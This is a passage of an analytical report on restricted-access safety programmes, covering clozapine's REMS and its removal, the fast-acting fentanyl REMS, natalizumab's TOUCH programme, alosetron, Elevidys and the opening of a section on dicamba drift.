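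The manufacturers changed the programme's operator in 2021. The old records had so many duplicates and gaps that every doctor, pharmacy and patient had to enrol again. The new system opened on 15 November, and treatment was again interrupted. Four days later the FDA stopped enforcing most of the rules, according to the Clozapine Product Manufacturers Group (2024). Pharmacists could then dispense clozapine without authorisation, but they could not do the same with isotretinoin when iPLEDGE locked out its users the following month.

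The FDA first wrote in its 2024 briefing that fully enforcing the programme could withhold or delay treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. It later withdrew that figure in a correction and reported that 64,208 patients had obtained clozapine through the programme's formal exceptions (FDA, 2024). The 64,208 does not include patients whose pharmacies ignored the programme. The agency estimated that only about 65% of outpatients were still taking part in it.

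The new system also made the record of harm less reliable. Staff had to enter neutrophils per microlitre, but many laboratories report thousands per microlitre, so some staff entered a healthy count of 8,000 as 8, which would indicate an almost total loss of neutrophils. The number of patients recorded with severe neutropenia rose to 5,467 in the first reporting period under the new system, from between 94 and 241 in earlier periods. Thousands of false reports then entered the FDA's database of adverse events. Doctors reported harm from neutropenia in about 700 patients over two periods, but the registry obtained outcomes for only seven of them.

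### The decision of 2025

Since the registry couldn't show whether it was working, the FDA commissioned studies of hospital, insurance and veterans' records. Severe neutropenia still occurred, affecting 0.4% of veterans in their first year on the drug. Doctors also tested less often than the schedule on the label. Weekly testing would mean at least four tests a month, but new patients had a median of 2.1 in one study and 3.1 in another. Only about 63% of new patients had a blood count in the month before they started. Yet the researchers found very few deaths.

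On 19 November 2024 the FDA asked two advisory committees whether the REMS was necessary for safe use. They voted 14 to 1 that doctors and pharmacies needn't document and verify blood counts through it, and by the same margin that its training was unnecessary. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), most members trusted doctors to keep testing, as they do with other hazardous drugs that have no REMS. Several thought the programme's focus on neutropenia distracted from clozapine's other dangers. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, wanted monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach".

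The only dissenter was Walter Dunn, a psychiatrist at the veterans' health system in Los Angeles (Healio, 2024). He saw a role for the REMS in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, provided the system was simpler and pharmacists could waive the blood count for a patient who would otherwise go without clozapine.

The FDA announced in *Information on Clozapine* (2025) that from 24 February 2025 it no longer expected anyone to take part in the REMS, which it formally removed on 13 June. It still advises the same tests: weekly for six months, every two weeks until the end of the first year, and monthly after that. The label keeps its boxed warning, the most prominent kind the FDA uses, and patients receive a new leaflet (FDA, 2025). But the change loosens the safeguard, because pharmacists no longer have to check for a test result and a patient who skips the tests can now collect the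 drug.

Use may have grown since then, although the evidence is thin. Preusch and colleagues examined the records of about 200,000 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder at 62 US health organisations. After the February announcement, the average monthly rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patients, but the monthly number of new prescriptions fell from 154 to 140. The rate rose only because the number of patients in the records who had never taken clozapine fell by a third, and the study doesn't establish why. If health organisations that rarely prescribe clozapine dropped out of the data, the rate would have risen without any change in prescribing. The study had no comparison group and didn't count cases of neutropenia.

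In a survey that Preusch and colleagues cite, only about a fifth of 155 psychiatric nurses with advanced training said they were likely to prescribe clozapine once the REMS had ended. In *Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination*, Rubio (2026) discusses another obstacle, that insurers' payments don't reflect the extra care patients on clozapine need.

### Did the programme cause the low death rate?

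A low death rate among tested patients could mean that clozapine is safer than people feared, or that the tests prevent deaths. Any successful restriction creates this ambiguity, because the more harm it prevents, the less evidence remains that it is needed.

One can roughly estimate how many clozapine patients would die without any testing. *Non-chemotherapy drugs inducing agranulocytosis* found that, among cases reported to the FDA for all such drugs, the share that were fatal fell from 11.9% in 2004–2010 to 7.3% in 2021–2024. Doctors prescribe many of these drugs without compulsory tests, so part of the improvement since the 1970s probably has nothing to do with clozapine's registry. If 0.9% of clozapine patients developed agranulocytosis and 7.3% of those died, there would be between six and seven deaths for every 10,000 new patients. At the 20% rate for mianserin, there would be 18.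 The meta-analysis found 1.3. On these rough figures, testing prevents between about five and 17 deaths per 10,000 patients, so the objection is a good reason not to abandon the tests.

The objection has less force in the case of the FDA, which kept the tests as advice and abolished the check at the pharmacy. Doctors were already testing less often than the label advised, with few deaths. After the first year, even a planned reduction seems safe. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* cites a large cohort in which patients tested every three months were at no greater risk than those tested monthly. But new patients in the FDA's studies were typically having two or three tests a month, so their results are little evidence of what happens to a patient whose doctor forgets to test for two months, the failure the pharmacy check existed to catch.

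No wave of deaths followed in the years without enforcement after 2021, but this does not show that enforcement was unnecessary. Most outpatients were still in the programme, and the database in which extra cases would have shown up was full of false reports. If 15,000 Americans started clozapine each year, an assumed figure, the death rate in the meta-analysis would mean about two deaths a year. Chance alone would produce four or more in about one year in seven, so a doubling would also be hard to notice.

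The case for the FDA's decision therefore rests more on clozapine's benefits to patients than on proof that the check was useless. *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed* (de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui-Furukori, 2026) estimates that 10,000 more prescriptions could prevent up to 400 suicides and cause one death from agranulocytosis. The 400 is surely too high as a typical figure, because about 5% of people with schizophrenia die by suicide, or 500 in 10,000, and clozapine would have to prevent four out of five of those deaths.

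Even if clozapine prevented only a tenth as many suicides, 40 per 10,000 new patients, a small rise in its use could offset the extra deaths from ending the pharmacy check. Suppose deaths from neutropenia doubled, from 1.3 to 2.6 per 10,000. About 3.5% more patients would then have to start the drug to offset them. This estimate leaves out clozapine's other dangers, which would raise the figure, and the interruptions that existing patients would avoid, which would lower it. A rise of that size is plausible, but Preusch and colleagues' data can't confirm it.

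Dunn's proposal would have given up less protection. A check limited to the first 18 weeks would cover the period in which 84% of cases occur and exempt everyone who had taken the drug for longer. But doctors would still face the paperwork when deciding whether to prescribe clozapine, the stage at which most eligible patients miss out. The proposal would, however, have kept a registry running for the months in which any increase in deaths would be easiest to detect, whereas the FDA now has to rely mainly on voluntary reports.

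## Fast-acting fentanyl: a restriction that was not enforced

Under clozapine's original rules, a pharmacist needed a recent blood count before dispensing the drug. The FDA's programme for fast-acting fentanyl also limited the drug to patients who met a medical requirement, but for its first nine years pharmacists didn't have to see evidence that the patient met it.

Fentanyl is an opioid 50 to 100 times as strong as morphine. It works quickly when absorbed through the lining of the mouth or nose, and manufacturers have sold lozenges, tablets and sprays that deliver it this way. These products treat breakthrough pain, the sudden, severe flares that some cancer patients have even while taking other opioids around the clock.

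Opioids also suppress breathing, and a tiny amount of fentanyl can be fatal to someone who isn't used to them. Regular use builds tolerance to this effect. The FDA therefore approved the products only for cancer patients who were already taking opioids around the clock and were tolerant to them. FDA's *Questions and Answers* defines patients as opioid-tolerant if they have taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for a week or longer.

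Earlier restrictions had failed to limit the drugs to this group. The FDA approved the first of these products for home use, a lozenge called Actiq, in 1998, with educational programmes and warnings (FDA, 2018). In 2008 its manufacturer, Cephalon, sought approval to sell a newer tablet for other kinds of chronic pain. The FDA's advisers voted 17 to 3 against this after hearing that patients had died while taking the tablet for migraine and back pain. That year Cephalon also entered a criminal plea over allegations that it had promoted Actiq for patients who lacked tolerance or didn't have cancer, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

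### What the 2011 programme required

The FDA approved a single REMS for all these products in December 2011, and it began in March 2012. Doctors and pharmacies had to complete training and enrol, and wholesalers could supply only enrolled pharmacies. The doctor and patient had to sign an agreement about the drug's risks. The doctor had ten working days after the first prescription to send in the agreement, and the patient could collect up to three prescriptions in that time. A patient could therefore take the first doses, when a lack of tolerance is most dangerous, before the programme had received the signed agreement.

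When a patient brought in a prescription, most pharmacists sent its details to the programme through the electronic network that pharmacies use for insurance claims. The programme authorised the sale if the doctor was enrolled and the paperwork was in order. It didn't check whether the patient had been taking other opioids.

The agreement form for fast-acting fentanyl originally required the doctor to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". Some doctors and the manufacturers complained that this restricted clinical judgement. In November 2013 the FDA replaced it with a statement that the doctor understood which patients counted as tolerant. Doctors could sign the new statement truthfully even if their patient was not tolerant, which would have made the old statement false. The FDA also removed the patient's statement that they had to be taking another opioid regularly before starting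 fentanyl. It later wrote that the effect of these changes on prescribing was unclear.

### High scores and unsuitable patients

For *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues used a public-records request to obtain 4,877 pages of FDA documents covering the programme's first five years. The manufacturers had surveyed pharmacists, doctors and patients for each annual assessment, usually stopping at about 300 replies from each group. They and the FDA had agreed that understanding would count as adequate if 65% of the answers to a question were correct.

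The scores were well above that. After a year, 87% of doctors, 86% of pharmacists and 91% of patients knew that people without opioid tolerance should not take the products. After five years, the figures were 92%, 88% and 89%. Only 4–10% of the people contacted replied before the surveys closed, and those who did may have been better informed than the rest.

The FDA didn't ask for an analysis of prescription records until August 2015, more than three years after the launch. The manufacturers then reported that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, had not been taking enough opioids in the preceding week to count as tolerant. The FDA's 2018 briefing gave the figure from the same assessment as 42%. In the five-year assessment, the manufacturers analysed each product separately, and the share of patients without tolerance ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%.

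The programme's rules listed prescribing to such patients as a violation, for which the manufacturers could warn, suspend or remove a doctor. Yet every assessment from the second year onwards stated that the manufacturers had found no cases, and none reported removing a doctor for inappropriate prescribing. The manufacturers looked for violations in helpline calls, voluntary reports and the enrolment database, which would rarely show what else a patient was taking. Cerny and Harris criticised this approach as passive in an internal FDA review, *Review of the sixth Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Assessment Report* (2017). The programme was better at finding missing paperwork. In the year to October 2017, it identified 28 doctors who each had at least five patients without a completed form.

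Cerny and Harris concluded that the programme, then almost six years old, was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives". The FDA usually took eight to ten months to respond to an assessment, so its comments arrived when the next assessment was nearly due. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the FDA's parent department, found in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) that between 2014 and 2017 the FDA consistently responded to worrying data by asking for better data or doing its own analysis.

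The FDA had some reason for caution, because the prescription records might have missed opioids that patients obtained elsewhere, and a stricter programme could have kept the drugs from people dying of cancer. But the definition of tolerance was precise enough that the agency could have requested this analysis at the start.

### Two studies with different answers

A month after Rollman and colleagues published their review, Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) judged the programme more favourably in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*. They examined claims from 2010 to 2014 in Medicare's drug plan, which covers older and disabled Americans. They projected the trend from before the programme forward and compared it with what happened. Doris Auth worked at the FDA and had helped to oversee Cerny and Harris's review.

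Before the programme began, an average of 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. The share fell by 22.5% in relative terms at launch, and then by about 2% a month. By those figures, it was about 23% at first and roughly 10% by the end of 2014, far below the manufacturers' figures of 34.6–55.4%.

A third study, *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* (Jeffery, Chaisson and colleagues, 2020), used records from a large private insurer and helps explain the difference.

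| | Manufacturers' analysis | Fleischman and colleagues | Jeffery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | National prescription database | Medicare drug plan | Private insurer, including its Medicare plans |
| Period | March 2012 to October 2015 | 2010 to 2014 | 2007 to 2016 |
| Test for tolerance | Sufficient dose for the seven days before the first fentanyl prescription | Sufficient average dose over any of five periods, from 7 to 90 days | Sufficient dose on each of the previous seven days |
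| Share without tolerance | 34.6–55.4%, depending on the product | 30% before the launch, falling afterwards | 36% over the whole period |

Different definitions of tolerance probably explain much of the gap. Suppose a patient fills a prescription for 27 days of morphine at 90 mg a day, then starts fentanyl 30 days later, after a three-day gap. The patient's average over those 30 days is 81 mg a day, so Fleischman and colleagues would count the patient as tolerant. The other two studies would not, because the patient had no morphine for the last three days. Jeffery and colleagues compared definitions among privately insured patients starting fentanyl skin patches, a different product, and found that 35% were tolerant by the strictest definition and 72% by the loosest.

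The baselines differ too. All the manufacturers' data come from after the launch, so they can't show whether prescribing had improved. A programme can reduce the share of unsuitable patients and still leave that share unacceptably high. Jeffery and colleagues' results are consistent with this. By the strict definition, the share of new patients with tolerance rose by about 18 percentage points between 2007 and 2016, but that period includes several years before the programme, so the programme can't be credited with all of the rise.

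Total prescribing in Medicare fell by 26.7% when the programme began, but started to rise about a year later and was near its earlier level by the end of 2014, even though fewer doctors were prescribing the drugs. The total includes repeat prescriptions, so it could rise even as unsuitable first prescriptions fell. Across the whole country, however, the FDA estimated that prescriptions fell every year, from 167,000 in 2010 to 40,000 in 2017.

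Use in Medicare initially fell by almost the same proportion among patients with cancer (26.9%) and without it (27.0%). The programme therefore seems to have discouraged the intended use as much as the unapproved ones. Nobody knows how many cancer patients went without treatment, because the manufacturers' assessments didn't have to cover access.

There is little sign that harm fell. The FDA found that poison centre calls about deaths or other major medical outcomes involving these products rose after the launch, even after adjusting for population. Abuse per prescription also appeared to rise, while it fell or stayed level for comparable opioids. These trends rest on few cases, and the records don't show whether the people harmed lacked tolerance.

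### Asking for a signature instead of evidence

The programme relied mainly on attestation, in which someone signs a statement that a condition is met or that they understand it. Isotretinoin's yellow stickers worked in much the same way. Verification, in which someone else checks the evidence, is easier for opioid tolerance than for a promise to use contraception. Tolerance depends on recent doses, which the pharmacy's own records or a state prescription database would often show.

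A check of those records would have wrongly flagged some patients, such as those who had paid cash or used another insurer. Jeffery and colleagues studied a sample of 939 treatment episodes, mostly involving other opioids. Insurance claims showed no evidence of tolerance in 548 episodes, but doctors' electronic records did in 40 of those. A check based on claims would therefore have been wrong about at least 7% of the patients it stopped. A phone call to the doctor could have settled many of these cases.

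Many doctors seem to have understood the restriction but disagreed with it, so training was a poor substitute for enforcement. In the fourth year's survey, 34% said they prescribed the products for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. Their most common reasons were the drugs' effectiveness, their speed and the failure of other treatments. In the following year's survey, only 18% thought the label allowed this use.

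Using a drug for an unapproved purpose is legal, and the FDA said in 2018 that it hadn't necessarily designed the programme to prevent such use. In Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*, Fleischman pointed out that the agency has no power to stop doctors from prescribing for unapproved purposes. But prescribing to patients without opioid tolerance was a separate problem, and the FDA could have used the 2007 drug law to make pharmacies check for tolerance.

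The manufacturers' conflict of interest also gave them little reason to look hard for violations. Fleischman and colleagues link the recovery in Medicare prescribing to Subsys, a fentanyl spray that became the most commonly prescribed of these products. They cite reports that its manufacturer, Insys, marketed it aggressively and guided doctors and patients through the programme's requirements. Federal prosecutors charged the company's founder with racketeering in 2017. A requirement for a week of earlier opioid prescriptions would be harder for a sales team to get around than a form.

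### A real check, and the end of the products

In August 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether to change the programme. Their chair, the anaesthesiologist Raeford Brown, thought the products should never have been approved, according to Pink Sheet's *TIRF REMS Debate*. The FDA kept them on the market and tightened the restriction. It announced the changes in March 2019 and approved them in December 2020. They took effect on 29 March 2021, more than five years after the manufacturers reported that half the patients lacked tolerance.

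Doctors now had to document the patient's tolerance with every prescription. Before each sale, the pharmacist also had to check the patient's tolerance, for example in a state database or the pharmacy's own records, and then get authorisation from the programme. Hospitals had to write their own procedures for checking inpatients. The FDA also required a registry of outpatients to track overdoses, addiction and accidental exposure. Everyone already certified had to retrain and enrol again.

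This was much closer to verification, but the rules also let pharmacists consult the prescribing doctor, and a pharmacist who did only that would still be taking the doctor's word. The inspector general was concerned instead that doctors might conclude the FDA accepted use for other kinds of pain, because the programme's new goals no longer mentioned prescribing "only to appropriate patients".

No published study appears to have measured whether the new rules reduced prescribing to patients without tolerance, and few patients were left to study. About 24,000 Americans received the products in 2010 and 5,000 in 2017. By August 2024, when the manufacturers announced they would stop production, fewer than 150 patients were receiving them, according to FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*. Production ended on 30 September 2024. The FDA had not asked the manufacturers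 to stop, and it told doctors to move the remaining patients to other treatments.

It is unclear how much the restriction contributed to the decline. The FDA had earlier suggested that the programme's burden, insurers' decisions and wider concern about opioids might all have contributed. Pharma Now's *TIRF Manufacturers Discontinue All Products as REMS Obligations Remain Fully Active* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the programme was still binding on every manufacturer that held an approval, even though the products had been discontinued.

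## Natalizumab and alosetron: drugs withdrawn and returned for fewer patients

Natalizumab, for multiple sclerosis, and alosetron, for irritable bowel syndrome, left the market because each had caused rare but severe complications. Many patients still wanted them, whereas hardly anyone still used the fast-acting fentanyl products when those left the market. Like clozapine, natalizumab and alosetron came back under conditions that gave only some patients access.

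### A rare brain infection

In multiple sclerosis (MS), immune cells attack the brain and spinal cord, usually in relapses followed by some recovery. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, keeps immune cells out of the brain, and patients normally receive an infusion every four weeks. The FDA approved it in 2004. *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* recounts that three patients taking it, two with MS and one with Crohn's disease, then developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), and two of them died. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew the drug in February 2005, four months after approval.

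PML is a brain infection caused by the JC virus, which 50–90% of adults carry without symptoms. When the immune system is weak, the virus can destroy the cells that insulate nerve fibres. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) cites survival rates of 70% or higher, but survivors can have lasting disabilities.

Researchers checked the other patients who had taken natalizumab and found no further cases. In mid-2006 the FDA let the drug return for relapsing MS. According to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*, the new terms limited it to patients with highly active disease.

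Every US patient taking natalizumab had to join a programme called TOUCH (Tysabri Outreach: Unified Commitment to Health). *Multiple sclerosis, natalizumab, and PML* explains that only accredited infusion centres could give the drug, and that they had to file monthly reports designed to catch every case of PML. The programme also warned doctors not to combine natalizumab with other drugs that suppress the immune system. Its database recorded each patient's infusions and any earlier treatment with such drugs.

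In 2006 nobody could tell which patients were most likely to develop PML. TOUCH therefore admitted people with very different risks, on condition that their doctors tracked what happened to them.

### How researchers found out who was at risk

Three more cases had appeared by 2008, and 42 by March 2010. By the end of February 2012 there were 212 among 99,571 patients worldwide, or 2.1 per 1,000. In *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) used records from routine treatment, clinical studies and a Swedish registry to identify three risk factors: antibodies to the JC virus, which show past exposure to it; earlier use of immunosuppressants; and longer treatment with natalizumab. The researchers all worked for Biogen Idec, according to MDedge's *Algorithm May Help Cut PML Risk With Natalizumab*.

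The evidence about antibodies came from only 54 people with PML who had given blood before their diagnosis, all of whom had tested positive. In a study that Glenn and colleagues describe, 56.3% of patients had antibodies before treatment. If antibodies made no difference to the risk, the chance that all 54 would have them would be about 3 in 100 trillion (0.563⁵⁴).

Bloomgren and colleagues put the risk for patients without antibodies at 0.09 per 1,000 or less. The true figure could have been zero, since none of the 54 had tested negative. If one of them had, scaling up to all 212 cases would give about four cases among some 43,500 patients without antibodies, or 0.09 per 1,000. The highest-risk group had antibodies, had taken immunosuppressants and had been on natalizumab for 25 to 48 months. Its rate was 11.1 per 1,000, at least 120 times the rate for patients without antibodies.

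TOUCH could not have produced this result alone, because its database didn't include antibody results until February 2012. Its compulsory reports recorded how long patients had taken the drug and which of them fell ill, but identifying antibody status as the strongest predictor required blood samples collected before patients fell ill.

Later researchers replaced the yes-or-no antibody result with an index of antibody levels. Glenn and colleagues report that a patient with an index above 1.5 has a 1 in 113 chance of PML after two to four years of treatment, while someone who tests negative has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. But in one study, 10.9% of patients who began without antibodies acquired them during treatment, so doctors are advised to repeat the test about every six months.

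On the 2012 figures, keeping natalizumab off the market would have denied it to about 470 patients for each case of PML avoided. Excluding only patients with antibodies would have denied it to about 260 per case and avoided nearly as many cases. Excluding only the highest-risk group would have denied it to about 90 per case, but most cases would still have occurred, because only about one in 20 antibody-positive patients in TOUCH had previously taken immunosuppressants.

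In 2006 the FDA could also have just issued a stronger warning, which would have spared doctors and patients the enrolment and monthly reports. But that warning couldn't have mentioned antibodies, and without compulsory reporting researchers would probably have missed some of the cases that revealed the pattern.

### Did the programme lower the risk?

Knowing who was at risk didn't immediately reduce the number of cases. The worldwide rate rose from 2.1 per 1,000 patients in 2012 to almost 4 in 2015. Giovannoni, Kappos and colleagues found in *Updated incidence of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leucoencephalopathy* (2019) that it levelled off between 4.08 and 4.24 in mid-2016. Glenn and colleagues reported that it had fallen to 3.43 by February 2024.

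That measure divides all cases so far by everyone who has ever taken the drug, so it tends to rise as patients stay on treatment longer. Giovannoni and colleagues also looked at patients receiving their 37th to 72nd infusions, when PML is most common. Their PML rate fell between 2014 and 2018, but the number who had reached that stage grew.

TOUCH did little to steer high-risk patients away from the drug. It didn't exclude people with antibodies, and *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises it for not requiring doctors to report antibody results, which some doctors never obtained. *A decade of natalizumab and PML* (2016) argues that US regulators had quietly transferred the risk to doctors and patients by giving them more information and monitoring. Every US patient was in TOUCH, so there was also no untracked group for comparison.

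France provides better evidence that restriction can lower the risk. It introduced recommendations for reducing the risk of PML in 2013. The rate of PML had been rising by 45% a year, but over the next three years it fell by 23% a year, or by more than half in total, according to *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Incidence and Risk Stratification Among Natalizumab Users in France* (2020).

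Under a plan Sweden began in 2012, doctors advised natalizumab patients to switch to another highly effective drug if their risk of PML increased. Figueiredo (2021), in *Drop in PML With Tysabri Use in Sweden Likely Due to Risk Management Plan*, reports that the share of natalizumab patients with antibodies dropped from 63.9% to 37.8%. Sweden had only one case of PML between 2013 and 2018, in a patient whose care didn't follow the national guidelines. A little over 1,000 patients took the drug in a typical year, so at the 2011 and 2012 rate there would have been about a dozen cases over that period.

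The Swedish study, Kågström, Fält and colleagues (2021), *Reduction of the risk of PML in natalizumab treated MS patients in Sweden*, also reports a sixfold difference between Sweden (0.7 cases per 1,000 person-years) and the world (4.15). But 4.15 appears to be the manufacturer's count per 1,000 patients. On a common basis, the gap is much smaller:

| | Patients treated | Cases | Cases per 1,000 patients | Cases per 1,000 patient-years |
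|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, to July 2019 | 201,384 | about 820 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| France, 2007–2016 | 6,318 | 45 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Sweden, 2006–2018 | 3,128 | 9 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

The Swedish plan depended on having another treatment for high-risk patients. Many switched to rituximab, which Swedish doctors prescribed for MS although it was not formally approved for that use. Ocrelizumab, which works in a similar way, controls MS about as well as natalizumab and carries a far lower risk of PML. In 2006, refusing a patient natalizumab could leave active disease poorly controlled, but this became less likely as alternatives appeared.

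### Longer gaps between infusions

Data from TOUCH later suggested that antibody-positive patients could lower their risk of PML without stopping the drug by receiving infusions less often than every four weeks. Zhovtis Ryerson, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of natalizumab-associated PML in patients with MS is reduced with extended interval dosing*, compared patients who had done this with patients on the standard schedule, drawing on 35,521 antibody-positive people in TOUCH. The risk was 94% lower for patients who had received 15 or fewer infusions in their last 18 months of treatment, and 88% lower for those who had spent at least six months on a longer interval at any point. The average interval was only one to two weeks longer than usual.

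Those percentages may overstate the benefit. Most patients on longer intervals had already spent over two years on the standard schedule without developing PML, so the group may have been less susceptible to begin with. The difference is also smaller when patients are compared by number of infusions. Between the 49th and 60th infusions, the rate was 1.45 per 1,000 among patients who had spent six months or more on longer intervals and 4.14 among those who hadn't, a reduction of about 65%. But only two cases occurred in the first group, so this estimate is uncertain too. Biogen funded the study and employed several of its authors.

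Zhovtis Ryerson's *Natalizumab Extended Interval Dosing (EID) is Associated with a Reduced Risk*, an update with data to June 2022, put the reduction at 80% to 96%, depending on how a longer interval was defined. *Safety and efficacy of extended versus standard interval dosing of natalizumab in multiple sclerosis patients* pooled several studies and found no significant difference in PML, but its confidence interval ran from a 76% reduction to almost a fivefold increase, so it hardly contradicts the TOUCH results.

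A longer interval is an improvement only if the drug still controls MS. The TOUCH data can't show whether it does, because the program recorded infusions and infections but not relapses. In the pooled studies, patients on longer intervals did no worse on relapses, disability or brain scans. But Zhovtis Ryerson and colleagues cite computer simulations in which gaps of six to eight weeks might not give enough protection.

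### Alosetron: choosing patients by need

Alosetron slows the passage of food through the gut and relieves irritable bowel syndrome in people whose main symptom is diarrhoea. It can also cause severe constipation and ischaemic colitis, in which a lack of blood damages part of the bowel. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2000. Patients campaigned for its return, and in 2002 the FDA allowed it back for women with severe disease.

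Trials show why patients wanted alosetron. *Pharmacotherapy for Irritable Bowel Syndrome* reports that about one in four patients treated improves overall because of the drug and about one in 800 develops ischaemic colitis, so roughly 200 patients improve for each one who develops colitis. Full withdrawal prevented those cases of colitis but also took the drug away from the much larger number of patients it helped.

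A risk of one in 800 is also easy to miss before approval. If 800 people take a drug in a trial, there is a 37% chance that none will have the complication. *Efficacy and safety of 5-hydroxytryptamine 3 receptor antagonists in irritable bowel syndrome* found nine cases of ischaemic colitis among patients taking alosetron in the pooled trials and none in the control groups.

The 2002 restriction on alosetron selected patients by how much they stood to gain, whereas Swedish doctors later selected patients for natalizumab by their risk of harm. According to *Randomised clinical trial*, a study of alosetron in women with severe disease, 20–55% of people with IBS have severe symptoms. Limiting the drug to severe cases would therefore exclude 45–80% of patients. The limit to women was not new, since the FDA had never approved alosetron for men.

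Such a rule can prevent many cases without making the drug safer for those who take it. As with thalidomide, the number of cases may be low only because few people at risk take the drug, so a low number would be poor evidence that the programme's checks worked.

A stronger warning would have kept alosetron available to women with moderate symptoms, some of whom might reasonably have accepted the risk. It would also have let doctors prescribe it for mild symptoms, where the benefit is smaller and the risk of colitis may be no lower. IBS itself is rarely dangerous, so the FDA had less reason to tolerate severe complications than it did with clozapine or natalizumab.

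*A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* reports that in 2023 the United States stopped requiring patients to enrol in a REMS to take alosetron, because studies had found the drug safer than doctors first thought. US gastroenterology guidelines still recommend it only for women with severe symptoms who have tried conventional treatment. The review calls for research into whether more patients could take it safely. Two decades of restricted use could provide little evidence on this, because patients outside the restrictions had mostly not taken the drug.

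Men in Japan can take ramosetron, a drug related to alosetron that hasn't been linked to ischaemic colitis. In trials that included both sexes, 47–51% of patients responded to ramosetron, compared with 27–32% on a placebo.

### Elevidys: a restriction based on a few cases

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles and mostly affects boys. Patients receive it once, and doctors can't reverse the treatment. In June 2025 the FDA announced that two boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment. Both were hospitalized within two months of the infusion. The manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped supplying Elevidys to US patients who couldn't walk.

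In July Sarepta said it had agreed to the FDA's request for a boxed warning about liver damage, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS* (2025). On 14 November the FDA approved the warning and limited Elevidys to patients aged four or older who can walk. According to the FDA's press release, the new label recommends weekly liver tests for at least three months and that patients stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months.

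The evidence for limiting treatment to patients who could walk was thin compared with the evidence on natalizumab. The FDA described three severe cases, the two deaths and one boy who survived, all in patients who couldn't walk. Neither of its announcements gives the number of patients treated in each group, so it is hard to tell how much the three cases show. If half the treated patients couldn't walk, all three cases would fall in that group by chance one time in eight. If a fifth couldn't walk, the chance would be one in 125.

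The FDA still had good reason to act before it could measure the risk precisely. Patients can't stop Elevidys after the infusion, as they can stop natalizumab when a test result changes. A warning alone would have left families to weigh a fatal risk that doctors couldn't yet quantify. Full withdrawal would have taken the treatment from boys who could walk, even though none of the three cases had occurred among them. But the boys who lost access had more advanced disease and little time to wait for better evidence.

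It is unclear how boys who can't walk might regain access. The FDA ordered Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year after treatment, with regular liver tests. If fatal liver failure occurs in one patient in 500, a study of that size has a 67% chance of recording no deaths from it. The study should provide more information about milder liver damage. But if it enrols only patients covered by the new label, it will provide no direct evidence on boys who can't walk. TOUCH, by contrast, could show which natalizumab patients were at risk because it kept treating and tracking people in both high-risk and low-risk groups.

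Elevidys was still on sale in July 2026, when Sarepta appointed a new chief executive. Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that its sales were declining and competitors were emerging.

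## Dicamba: conditions of use that were tightened while the damage continued

A patient who takes natalizumab accepts its risks in return for its benefits, but a farmer who sprays the weedkiller dicamba gets the benefit while much of the risk falls on the neighbours.

American farmers have used the weedkiller dicamba for more than fifty years. Because it also kills many crops and trees, they mostly sprayed it before their crops came up. By the early 2000s many weeds had become resistant to glyphosate, the main ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, so the company developed soybeans and cotton that tolerate dicamba. Farmers who plant them can spray dicamba "over the top", directly onto the growing crop. Monsanto and two other companies also reformulated dicamba to make it evaporate less.

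Wind can still carry dicamba droplets off the field during spraying. The chemical can also evaporate hours or even days later, especially in hot weather, and drift a mile or more. Vulnerable plants include grapes, peas, potatoes, fruit trees, oaks and ordinary soybeans, according to the federal appeals judge Fletcher (2020), in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*.

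US companies can't sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it, and the EPA has to weigh the pesticide's economic, social and environmental costs against its benefits. Users must follow the conditions on the label, and the states do most of the enforcement. For riskier products, the agency can require restricted use, a form of gated access in which only certified applicators, or people they supervise, may apply the pesticide.

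### Tighter rules each time

When the EPA first approved over-the-top dicamba in 2016, it expected the label's conditions to "eliminate any offsite exposures". The agency tightened those conditions three times in the next four years. The table draws on Fletcher's account; the EPA's review of the 2021 season, *Status of Over-the-Top Dicamba* (Tindall, Becker and colleagues, 2021); and the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's ruling in *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024).

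| Season | Main conditions added | Incidents in EPA's records | Acres damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wind of 15 mph or less; no spraying if rain is expected within 24 hours; 110-foot buffer downwind | about 1,400 | 3.6 million |
| 2018 | Wind of 3–10 mph; spraying only between sunrise and sunset; restricted use, with dicamba training | about 3,000 | 1.1 million by mid-July, in 18 states |
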